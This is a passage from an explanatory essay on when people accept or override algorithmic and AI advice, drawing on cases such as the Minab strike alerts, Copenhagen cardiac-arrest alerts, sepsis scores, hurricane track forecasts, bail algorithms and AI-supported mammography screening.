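It is less clear that the people who reviewed the target could have known their information was outdated. According to Semafor, they had little reason to doubt it unless they compared old and new satellite photographs, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. But *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) reports that three sources told CNN the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them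 for "expediency".

If the CNN account is right, automation bias is at best a partial explanation. Officials who dismissed the alerts were overriding correct advice from software, even if they or others also accepted a false target from it. Like the coordinator in the Channel disaster, they would have had a way to check what they believed and not used it.

Time was short mainly because there were so many targets. The Decoder reports that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours for a team of 20. A commander can make time for this by assigning more analysts or striking fewer targets, but a Patriot crew with one minute to act had neither option.

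## Why do people reject advice that is right?

If CNN's account of the Minab strike is right, officials ignored software alerts that could have prevented it. Dispatchers in Copenhagen missed some cardiac arrests while a correct warning was on their screens, although most of the warnings they saw were false. In laboratory experiments, people have rejected good advice when they had less reason to distrust it.

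### Losing faith in a model that errs

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people competed with a statistical model. In three of them, participants and the model predicted how well business-school students had done, using the same facts, such as test scores and interview ratings. In the first experiment, participants then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. In the other two experiments, participants estimated how American states ranked by number of airline passengers.

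Four experiments varied whether participants saw a model's results on practice cases, their own, both or neither before choosing whether to use the model. In all four, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. This was true even of people who had watched the model beat the human forecaster, though in one experiment that difference could have been chance. The human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and nearly twice as large in forecasts about states. Seeing the model err lowered confidence in it in every experiment, while seeing a person err lowered confidence in the person in only one.

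These participants knew nothing that the model didn't, so they had no broken leg to justify overriding it. In the first experiment, the model would have earned them $1.78 on average, missing the target more than eight times in ten. It was reasonable to think less of the model after seeing that, but it was a mistake to switch to their own forecasts, which would have earned $1.38.

People are more willing to accept imperfect advice when they have some control over it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports that participants who could modify an algorithm's forecasts, even slightly, were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm and performed better as a result. A dispatcher can't modify an on-screen alert and can only act on it or ignore it.

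### When people prefer the algorithm

By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found in experiments that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. They acknowledge that people rely more on friends in matters of taste, such as choosing books or jokes. They also describe the 2015 result more narrowly than many writers do, as a finding about people who have just seen an algorithm err.

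The 2015 data support that reading. In the first experiment, participants who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of five and in themselves at 2.70. Those who had seen only the model's results rated their confidence in the model at 2.49 and in themselves at 2.60. The same people may therefore appreciate a model's advice before they see it make mistakes and be averse to it afterwards.

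It also matters whose judgement the algorithm would replace. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to bet on the model over another participant than over themselves, though this compares separate experiments. In a later fact-checking study, Agarwal and Moehring attributed the neglect of AI advice mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information. Some apparent dislike of algorithms may therefore be confidence in one's own judgement. Working operators are exposed to both influences, because they see an aid's mistakes for years and compare it with their own trained judgement.

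### Why most alarms can be false

When emergencies are rare, even a good aid makes many visible mistakes. If 1% of 10,000 cases are emergencies, an aid that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other cases | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All cases | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

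Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real. Catching every emergency would raise that share only to 17%, whereas halving the false alarms would raise it to 27%. How common emergencies are matters even more. If they made up 10% of cases, two-thirds of the same aid's alarms would be real, so clinicians may trust an aid in intensive care but not on an ordinary ward.

Operators usually have their own opinion of a case, and the alarms they disagree with are even less reliable than alarms overall. Suppose the operator would have recognised 80 of the 90 flagged emergencies unaided and correctly dismissed all 495 false alarms. The aid's alarms then contradict the operator 505 times and are right ten times. An operator who ignores every such alarm is right 98% of the time, but ten people go without help. Someone who gets one such disputed alarm per shift, five shifts a week, would wait about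 ten weeks on average for a real one, and might never learn which alarm was real.

The action threshold implies that ignoring these alarms is a mistake if a missed emergency is more than about 50 times as bad as a needless response. Many people would say that a death is far worse than 50 wasted ambulance trips. But if a nurse takes ten minutes to check each alarm, checking 505 of them takes 84 hours, and other patients may come to harm in that time. The nurse's habit of ignoring alarms can therefore be reasonable even when it leads to a death. HM Coastguard staff had a similar habit of assuming that callers from small boats were exaggerating.

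### The Copenhagen trial

In the Copenhagen trial of cardiac-arrest alerts, the software recognised 85.0% of cardiac arrests across all the calls it processed, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. But when dispatchers suspected an arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time, about three times as often as the software was when it flagged one.

Blomberg and colleagues randomised whether dispatchers saw an alert when the software flagged a suspected cardiac arrest. Among the flagged calls that were confirmed as arrests, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the 318 with a visible alert and 90.5% of the 336 without one, a difference that could easily be chance. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups. Dispatchers gave instructions for chest compressions in 64.8% of calls with an alert and 61.9% without.

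The trial had enough calls to detect a large benefit but not a modest one. If dispatchers had followed every alert, their recognition rate would have risen by 9.5 percentage points, a gain clearly distinguishable from chance. Instead, they missed 6.9% of arrests when they received alerts and 9.5% when they did not. If that difference is real, the alerts prevented more than a quarter of the misses, but the trial could neither establish this nor rule it out.

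Dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests that the software had correctly flagged on their screens. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that the dispatchers had not complied with the alerts, but had no data on their reasons. The researchers regretted not giving the dispatchers more training.

Dispatchers may have rejected the alerts because an alert that contradicted them was usually wrong. On the trial's count of 54 extra cardiac arrests against 1,519 extra dispatches, such an alert was right only about 3.4% of the time. Those odds may still justify sending the ambulance, but a dispatcher who doubted the alert had some grounds for it. Alert fatigue is an unlikely reason, because the whole centre saw only about five alerts a day.

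### Later results from dispatch centres

*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published since 2021. In one, software recognised cardiac arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for dispatchers. A 2023 follow-up by Blomberg and others found that only 17.1% of alerts were for real arrests, about the same as in the original trial. The software tended to miss arrests when callers described symptoms misleadingly, reported normal breathing or faced a language barrier. None of the 11 studies that developed new models checked their calibration.

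AI can also give instructions once someone has recognised a cardiac arrest. The Safar Center's *ChatCPR, A Readily Deployable AI-Enabled CPR Instructor* reports that an AI coach outperformed human dispatchers in every comparison based on real emergency calls. Those calls had already happened, so the test could not show whether a frightened caller would follow the coach.

The review found only one other randomised trial, and the dispatchers in it followed most of the advice. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied two Swedish regions where lower-priority patients sometimes wait for an ambulance. When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients and pressed a button. In about half of these cases, chosen at random, the screen then marked the patient at highest risk.

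With the advice, the ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs turned out to be worst in 68.3% of situations, compared with 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%. The improvement is uncertain. Spangler and colleagues warn that repeating the random step they used to fill in missing data can change whether the result is statistically significant, and Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias.

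The advice changed what dispatchers did. They chose the software's recommended patient 80.9% of the time when they could see its advice and 54.0% when they couldn't. Some may also have tried to get advice that the trial had withheld. Spangler and colleagues excluded 350 comparisons, nearly all because a dispatcher had requested another comparison of the same patients before sending an ambulance. Of these, 200 had begun in the group without advice, more than chance would easily explain.

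The Swedish dispatchers had asked for the advice, whereas the Copenhagen alerts interrupted calls. Following the Swedish advice also never meant a wasted trip, because the ambulance was going to one of the patients anyway. Either difference could explain why the Swedish advice was better received.

The dispatchers followed low-confidence advice almost as often as high-confidence advice (80.3% and 81.7% of the time), although the software's choice was right less often when its confidence was low (67.4% compared with 78.5%). Spangler and colleagues found no significant loss of compliance over nearly four years, but their best estimate was that the odds of following the advice fell by 2% a month. At that rate, compliance would have fallen from roughly 87% to 73%, so the trial does not rule out a slow loss of trust.

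### Sepsis warnings

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs, and prompt treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it, and each could choose the score that set off an alarm.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2021 external test of a proprietary sepsis prediction model, and several later tests, found poor discrimination and calibration. One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises in response adds little information.

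Staff had complained about the alerts before the 2021 test appeared. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused them in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. It points out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are scarce. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a 2024 study of two county emergency departments, found that the alerts caught too few cases to be useful and were about as good as random alerts at identifying patients without sepsis. Ignoring alerts that performed this poorly would not have been algorithm aversion.

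Epic released a second version in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own patients. The new version gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 82–92% of the time, compared with 65–84% for the old version. When the researchers set the alarm to catch 60% of cases, 13–26% of the flagged patients developed sepsis, up from 7–14% with the old version.

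The score that achieved this ranged from 14 in one health system to 37 in another. A score of 30 would therefore set off the alarm in some hospitals but not in others, and a nurse who changed jobs would have to relearn what it meant.

Counting by patient also makes the warnings look more reliable than they seem to someone receiving them one at a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the second version, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston, with the scores hidden from staff. Sepsis developed in 14.5% of the flagged stays, but it followed within eight hours of only about 4% of individual high scores, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

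Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. In the four health systems, muting for eight hours would have greatly reduced the number of alerts, and Wong and colleagues recommend it. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the model's discrimination fell almost to chance. Patients who develop sepsis often set off a false alert earlier, so muting silences the later, correct one. The simulation may overstate the harm, because a nurse who has seen the first alert may watch that patient more closely. Neither study measured whether the warnings saved lives.

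### How to tell the reasons apart

A log of ignored alerts does not show why operators ignored them. At least four explanations are possible, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What the operator is doing | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm aversion | Judging software's mistakes more harshly than a person's | Operators reject identical advice, with an identical record, more often when they think it comes from software |
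| Alarm fatigue | Paying less attention because there are so many alarms | Responses to equally reliable alarms fall as their number rises, and recover after a quiet period |
| Responsibility for the outcome | Avoiding the mistake that would bring more blame | Responses change when someone else becomes answerable for the decision |
| Justified distrust | Discounting alarms that are usually wrong | Responses rise when the alarms become more reliable, and the ignored ones are real too rarely to be worth acting on |

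Fatigue and justified distrust are easy to confuse because false alarms cause both. A simulation could separate them by assigning nurses to three groups. The first group would get 20 alarms per shift, 20% of them real, the second would get five alarms, also 20% real, and the third would get 20 alarms, 60% real. A higher response rate in the second group than in the first would show that the number of alarms matters, while a higher rate in the third than in the first would show that their reliability matters.

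Responsibility is the least studied factor in these settings, and it could make people either more or less likely to follow advice. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person, which gives an operator a reason to avoid relying on the software. But a dispatcher who ignores a correct alert leaves a record that an investigator can find, and that is a reason to follow even doubtful alerts.

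The right remedy depends on why dispatchers reject correct alerts. Blomberg and colleagues suggest both training dispatchers to trust the alerts and reducing the number of false ones. If the Copenhagen dispatchers were simply averse to software, training might have saved some of the patients they missed without much harm to their judgement. If they had learned that an alert they disagreed with was right only one time in 29, training them to obey would have found the same patients but led to about 28 extra dispatches for each one, and only a more accurate aid could have reduced that number.

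## When experts change the model's answer, do they improve it?

Unlike the Copenhagen dispatchers, hurricane forecasters can move a model's predicted track any distance, and a few days later they learn whether the storm passed closer to the model's position or to theirs. The forecast doesn't affect the storm's path, so analysts can measure both errors every time, a clean comparison that few other fields allow.

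### Hurricane forecasters and their models

Every six hours during a storm, the U.S. National Hurricane Center predicts the storm's position and maximum wind speed at eight points over the next five days. Traditional models solve the physical equations for atmospheric motion, which takes so long that the main American model finishes each run about an hour after the forecast has gone out. Forecasters therefore use the previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position. They also use consensus aids, which combine several models. One of these, HCCA, weights the models by their past performance and is designed to correct their usual errors.

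AI models learn from records of past weather instead of solving the equations. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Google's engineers worked closely with scientists at the hurricane centre to develop the DeepMind model. The table gives average track errors for 2025 in nautical miles, from the verification report by Cangialosi and colleagues.

| Time ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: HCCA | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: HCCA | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
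|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31.1 | 31.3 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 days | 49.2 | 52.5 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 38.7 |
| 3 days | 81.4 | 87.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 57.3 | 45.3 |
| 4 days | 113.9 | 118.4 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 81.5 | 56.7 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 162.4 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 121.3 | 87.3 |

The forecasters' errors two to four days ahead were 4–8% smaller than those of the consensus. This improvement is small and may not be typical. Over the three Atlantic seasons from 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts were about as accurate as the best consensus aids.

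Forecasters also made the forecast steadier. An evacuation is hard to plan when the predicted track swings back and forth every six hours, even if its average error is low. Over the same three years, the official four- and five-day forecasts changed less from one issue to the next than those of HCCA and the leading physics models.

The comparison changed with DeepMind's model, whose track errors in the Atlantic were 15–18% smaller than the official ones between one and three days ahead. Cangialosi and colleagues call this advantage slight. In the eastern Pacific the advantage appeared at longer lead times and was larger, reaching 27% at four days. The comparison uses versions of each model that are ready before the forecast goes out, so forecasters could in principle have copied DeepMind's track. Doing so would, on average, have reduced their errors in most of the table's rows.

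The forecasters may still have been right to depart from it. The AI models were new to the centre, forecasts from some of them sometimes arrived late, and DeepMind's model had no record to justify relying on it alone. The official forecasts had also set accuracy records at every time range in 2024 (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025, *Forecast Verification Report*). The Atlantic table compares 12 models and consensus aids over about 11 storms, so one might have beaten the forecasters by luck.

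Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to 6 September 2026, DeepMind's model again had smaller track errors than the official forecasts and every other publicly available model across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. This makes luck a less likely explanation for the model's accuracy, so a forecaster needs a better reason than in 2025 to move the track away from DeepMind's.

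The forecasters did better on wind speed. In the Atlantic in 2025 their errors were about the same as DeepMind's, and in the eastern Pacific they were smaller at every time range (10.5 knots at three days, compared with 12.9). They were also better than the models at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. From 2023 to 2025 they caught more of these episodes and scored higher on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. Most of that period came before the AI models, however, so these results are only weak evidence that forecasters can still improve on AI forecasts.

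An AI model can also be good at one task and poor at another. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), the European weather centre's AI model predicted storm tracks in 2025 better than its conventional model did, but had almost no skill at predicting storm strength. A forecaster who trusted its wind speeds because its tracks were accurate would have been badly misled.

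Experts may add little even when they perform as well as a model. Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, was hard to forecast because the winds steering it were weak and the models disagreed widely. Slides from NOAA, the hurricane centre's parent agency, show that an official forecast four days before landfall missed by 11 nautical miles. The official forecasts beat nearly every model, but DeepMind's model did as well or slightly better.

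### A fault in the child-protection scores

Hurricane forecasters try to improve on models that are working properly. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to test whether people could cope with a malfunctioning model.

When someone phones the county's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, software has given most cases a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that a child will be taken into care or that someone will report the child again. If the score for being taken into care is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

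For more than a year, some of the scores were wrong because the database sometimes returned a zero instead of a family's history, such as the number of earlier contacts with public services. Most were still close to what they should have been, but others were far off. After the county disclosed the fault, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the score each worker had seen with the score the software should have given. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the software was introduced.

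Workers saw the same score for cases that should have had different ones, so a worker who simply followed the score would have investigated these cases at the same rate. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the others. The results of the visits supported their choices, as the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

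Workers also resisted some scores that were too high. The software marked certain cases that workers could drop only with a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated 66% of all marked cases, but only 57% of those marked by mistake, and dropped the other 43% with approval. Below the highest scores, workers did not clearly show that they could spot overestimates.

No ethics board would let researchers give random false scores to people deciding whether a child is in danger. The fault did something similar to trained staff handling real families, and the correct scores are known. By contrast, participants in the laboratory experiments on automation bias, such as the radiologists who accepted false ratings, knew that nobody's health depended on their answers.

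These mistakes were unusually easy to catch, though, because the fault was not random. It kept family history out of the software, but the workers could still look up that history in the county's records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers hired later might not do as well. The results also don't show that anyone noticed the fault, because a worker who ignored the score and read the records would have made the same choices.

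Workers gave the scores some weight. The overall share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45% after the software was introduced, but it rose from 58% to 71% for cases that the correct score would have put in the top group. They seem to have used the score alongside the other evidence they were already considering.

### When nobody sees what would have happened

The child-protection results don't show how many children workers wrongly left without a visit, because investigators went only to the homes that workers chose to investigate. If a worker dropped a report, the county would learn that this was a mistake only if someone phoned again or the child came to harm.

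An override changes what happens, so it often prevents researchers from seeing what would have happened without it. They call this the selective labels problem, and it affects almost any attempt to judge overrides. In bail decisions, for example, a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a new offence in the city.

Suppose a judge and an algorithm each choose 80 of the same 100 defendants to release, with 70 on both lists, and the judge's decisions take effect. Nine of those 70 and three of the ten whom only the judge chose get into trouble before trial, so the judge's rate is 12 out of 80, or 15%. The ten whom only the algorithm chose stay in jail. The algorithm's rate would have been between 11% (9 out of 80), if all ten would have behaved, and 24% (19 out of 80), if none would have. The judge may have done much better or somewhat worse than the algorithm, and no one can tell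 which from the court's records.

This range is just as wide in real data. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm was 98% when they assumed that every jailed defendant would have behaved if released, and zero when they assumed that every one would have misbehaved.

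To narrow this down, Angelova and colleagues used the fact that judges took cases by rota. Defendants arrested at the same time and place got a judge more or less by chance, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. Some judges released nearly everyone, and their records show roughly what would happen if everybody went free. The researchers drew a line through all the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for groups with progressively lower risk scores to estimate how the algorithm would have done at any release rate.

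They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. This matters because a judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends may simply have a different action threshold. At the same release rate, a judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does will perform equally well, so any difference in performance comes from disagreement about who is risky.

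### Which bail judges beat the algorithm?

The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They jailed 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended jailing.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and about 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random. Defendants they released got into trouble 2.4 percentage points more often than those the algorithm would have released in the same numbers. These estimates are rough. The 95% range around the 69% runs from about 41% to 97%, so the evidence that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much stronger than the evidence that most did worse than chance.

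A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed a court date or were arrested again. If all defendants had been released, including those the judges jailed, an estimated 14.7% would have done so. The gap is small enough to be chance, but if the judges had been good at picking out dangerous people, the released group should have done clearly better than average.

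The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, mainly because of how they used facts it lacked. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts it used. They were also similar to their colleagues in experience, sex, race, politics and legal training, though former police officers were less likely to be among them.

| | Judges more likely to beat the algorithm | Other judges |
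|---|---|---|
| Factors they said mattered more when setting money bail | Mental health, drug use and ability to pay | Demographic factors such as race |
| Conditions of release | More often treatment or counselling | More often a payment |
| After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release | Less likely to overreact | Much more likely to jail low-risk defendants |

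The skill seems to persist. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after Angelova and colleagues allowed for statistical noise. But the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show reliably which ones the court should leave free to override.

These judges also had little chance to learn anything decisive. Most decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The report included some facts that the algorithm ignored, such as homelessness or signs of mental illness, but the judges rarely asked defendants any questions. A judge who heard more evidence might find more of the rare facts that justify an override, like Professor Glotz's broken leg.

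The results from Pennsylvania are consistent with this. The call workers were correcting scores that the software had calculated with data missing, while the judges were disagreeing with an algorithm that worked as designed. People can be good at noticing when an aid is missing relevant data and still be poor at improving its answer when the data are there.

Electoral pressure did not improve the judges' decisions either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail defendants just before a contested election. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

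### Radiologists with AI probabilities

Medicine has the same problem with missing outcomes. A doctor usually orders a confirming test only if a scan looks suspicious on first reading, so hospital records rarely show whether a radiologist was right to judge a patient healthy.

Agarwal and colleagues avoided this by comparing radiologists' readings with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. They gave old chest X-rays to 227 professional radiologists. Each radiologist read some from the image alone, some with an AI system's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. The specialists can be wrong, so the experiment measures agreement with experts and may miss errors that they share.

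The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most would have done better by copying its probabilities. They moved towards those probabilities but did not improve on average, because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. The probabilities improved accuracy when the AI's prediction was very confident or the radiologist was unsure, and reduced it when the prediction was uncertain or the radiologist was confident.

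The harm comes from radiologists counting the same image twice, once in their own reading and once in the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that someone whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight still gains from its advice, though less than they could. The best arrangement they found would send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without it. If radiologists combined the two readings correctly, it would be worth having them work with the AI much more often.

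### The Swedish screening trial

By contrast, a Swedish trial that used AI differently found that it improved breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women, randomly divided into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, the standard practice. In the other, an AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

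| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

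The researchers dealt with missing outcomes by following everyone for two years. A cancer that screening misses often grows until the woman notices it, and they counted these interval cancers. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. That difference could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes their caution that the trial was too small to show a reduction.

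The share of cancers found can rise without any fall in interval cancers, because it is the number found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Finding 29% more at screening would alone have raised the share from 73.8% to about 78%. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. Finding those early may save lives, but some might never have done any harm, and two years is too short to tell.

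Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a radiologist reads an X-ray better after seeing a probability. The Swedish trial instead compared two ways of running a clinic, and part of the benefit may have come from directing the second reader to the mammograms most likely to show cancer. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, and it did not report how often radiologists were right to overrule the AI. It therefore shows that radiologists and the AI together found more cancers than two radiologists without the AI, but not whether the radiologists improved the AI's answers.

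### What a hundred experiments found

The same distinction appears in the largest review of the subject, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), which combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The effects below are in standard deviations so that experiments that scored performance differently can be compared.

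| Person and AI together, compared with | Average effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The person, when the person did better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The AI, when the AI did better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The first row suggests that a company that tests its software only against unaided staff will usually find an improvement. That test doesn't show whether staff improve the software's answers, and the last row suggests that when the software is better than the staff, they usually make its answers worse.

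One of the experiments found both results, using the same design for two tasks: identifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People identified 81% of the birds correctly on their own and 90% with the AI. On the reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The bail judges fit this explanation, as do hurricane forecasters, who added more to wind speed forecasts in the eastern Pacific than to DeepMind's track forecasts.

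The review has limits. It chose the better of the person and the AI after seeing their solo scores, which tilts the comparison slightly against the combination because the winner may have been partly lucky. The results also varied enormously between experiments, and the review left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, which has probably moved many tasks from the third row of the table to the fourth.

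A later analysis is a little more hopeful. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reexamined the 74 papers in the review and found that only ten had told participants the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. The human and AI together scored 0.12 above the better of the two alone when participants got feedback and 0.17 below when they did not, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. When the AI also explained its advice, they scored 0.30 above with feedback and 0.31 below without it.

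No experiment in the review assigned feedback at random, so something else about those ten papers may explain the difference. Still, people may need to see outcomes to learn when to overrule an aid, in which case missing outcomes would be a problem for operators as well as researchers. A judge hears when a released defendant commits a new crime, but never finds out that someone in jail would have caused no trouble. That may be one reason the more experienced judges were no better at overriding the algorithm.

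## Which ways of presenting the advice help people use it well?

Many operators rarely learn whether they were right to overrule an aid, but designers can still change what operators see while deciding. An aid can recommend an action, add a confidence figure, explain its answer, show only its evidence, or wait to give its advice until the operator has made a first judgement.

### Commands and descriptions

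Ice on an aircraft can cause a stall. The pilot should usually lower the nose if the ice is on the wings and raise it if the ice is on the tail, and the wrong choice can make the stall worse. An aid can describe the problem or tell the pilot what to do.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* compares the two designs in a flight simulator. Nine pilots flew with descriptions, nine with commands and nine with no aid, and each made 20 approaches in icing conditions. Accurate advice of either kind helped. With inaccurate advice, pilots did worse than those who had no aid, especially when the advice came as a command.

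A pilot who reads that the tail has iced up still has to choose a response, and while doing so may notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as if it had. A command lets the pilot act without making that choice, which saves time when the command is right. The rectangle that SAROPS recommends is a command, and the coloured map behind it is a description. A planner who looked only at the rectangle could not notice that it depended on an implausible scenario.

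### Showing how sure the aid is

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a confidence display on 30 instructor pilots. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that used a neural network to detect icing and help them handle it. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw the aid's changing confidence in its current advice during the flight.

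The pilots who saw the changing figure had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

An aid's overall accuracy doesn't show which advice to doubt. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time overall, but 95% of the time in half of its cases and 65% in the other half. A pilot who knows only the 80% has to treat every recommendation alike, but if the aid shows which figure applies to each one, the pilot can save the extra checks for the 65% cases.

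An overall figure is still better than a guess. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises Canadian research on a device that helps soldiers avoid shooting their own side, including experiments by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009). The soldier points a rifle-mounted laser at a distant person, and if that person is a friendly soldier, a transponder on their helmet replies. If there is no reply, the person may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

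In a simulated version of this task, participants struggled to estimate the device's reliability. The researchers compared how readily each person fired with the best policy, given the share of enemies and the rewards for hits and mistakes. Participants who knew the device's true reliability trusted it and relied on it appropriately.

A soldier in the field needs to know how likely a silent figure is to be a friend, which depends on the proportion of friends in the area as well as the device's reliability. Suppose there are no civilians, friendly transponders fail to reply 20% of the time, and enemies never reply. If half the figures are friends, then of every 100 figures, 50 enemies and ten friends give no reply, so a silent figure has a 17% chance of being a friend. If 80% are friends, 20 enemies and 16 friends give no reply, and the chance is 44%.

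How the display shows reliability also matters. In a later experiment, a symbol that faded as the device became less reliable helped participants tell friends from enemies. They also relied on the device more appropriately when one symbol showed both the identification and its reliability than when the two were separate. This matters for a soldier watching a possible enemy, who has little time to look at a second gauge.

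Coaching people about their trust may help less than making the aid more transparent. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports that greater transparency helped people use an automated aid accurately, but that feedback meant to calibrate their trust had no benefit.

### Can people learn to correct a misleading figure?

Operators might learn to allow for confidence figures that are too high or too low. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this online with 200 people. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the truth.

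There were equal numbers of each colour, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence figures meant. The AI was right half the time in all four groups.

| Type of confidence figure | When the AI was usually right | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Above 75% | 55% | 87% |
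| Underconfident | Above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

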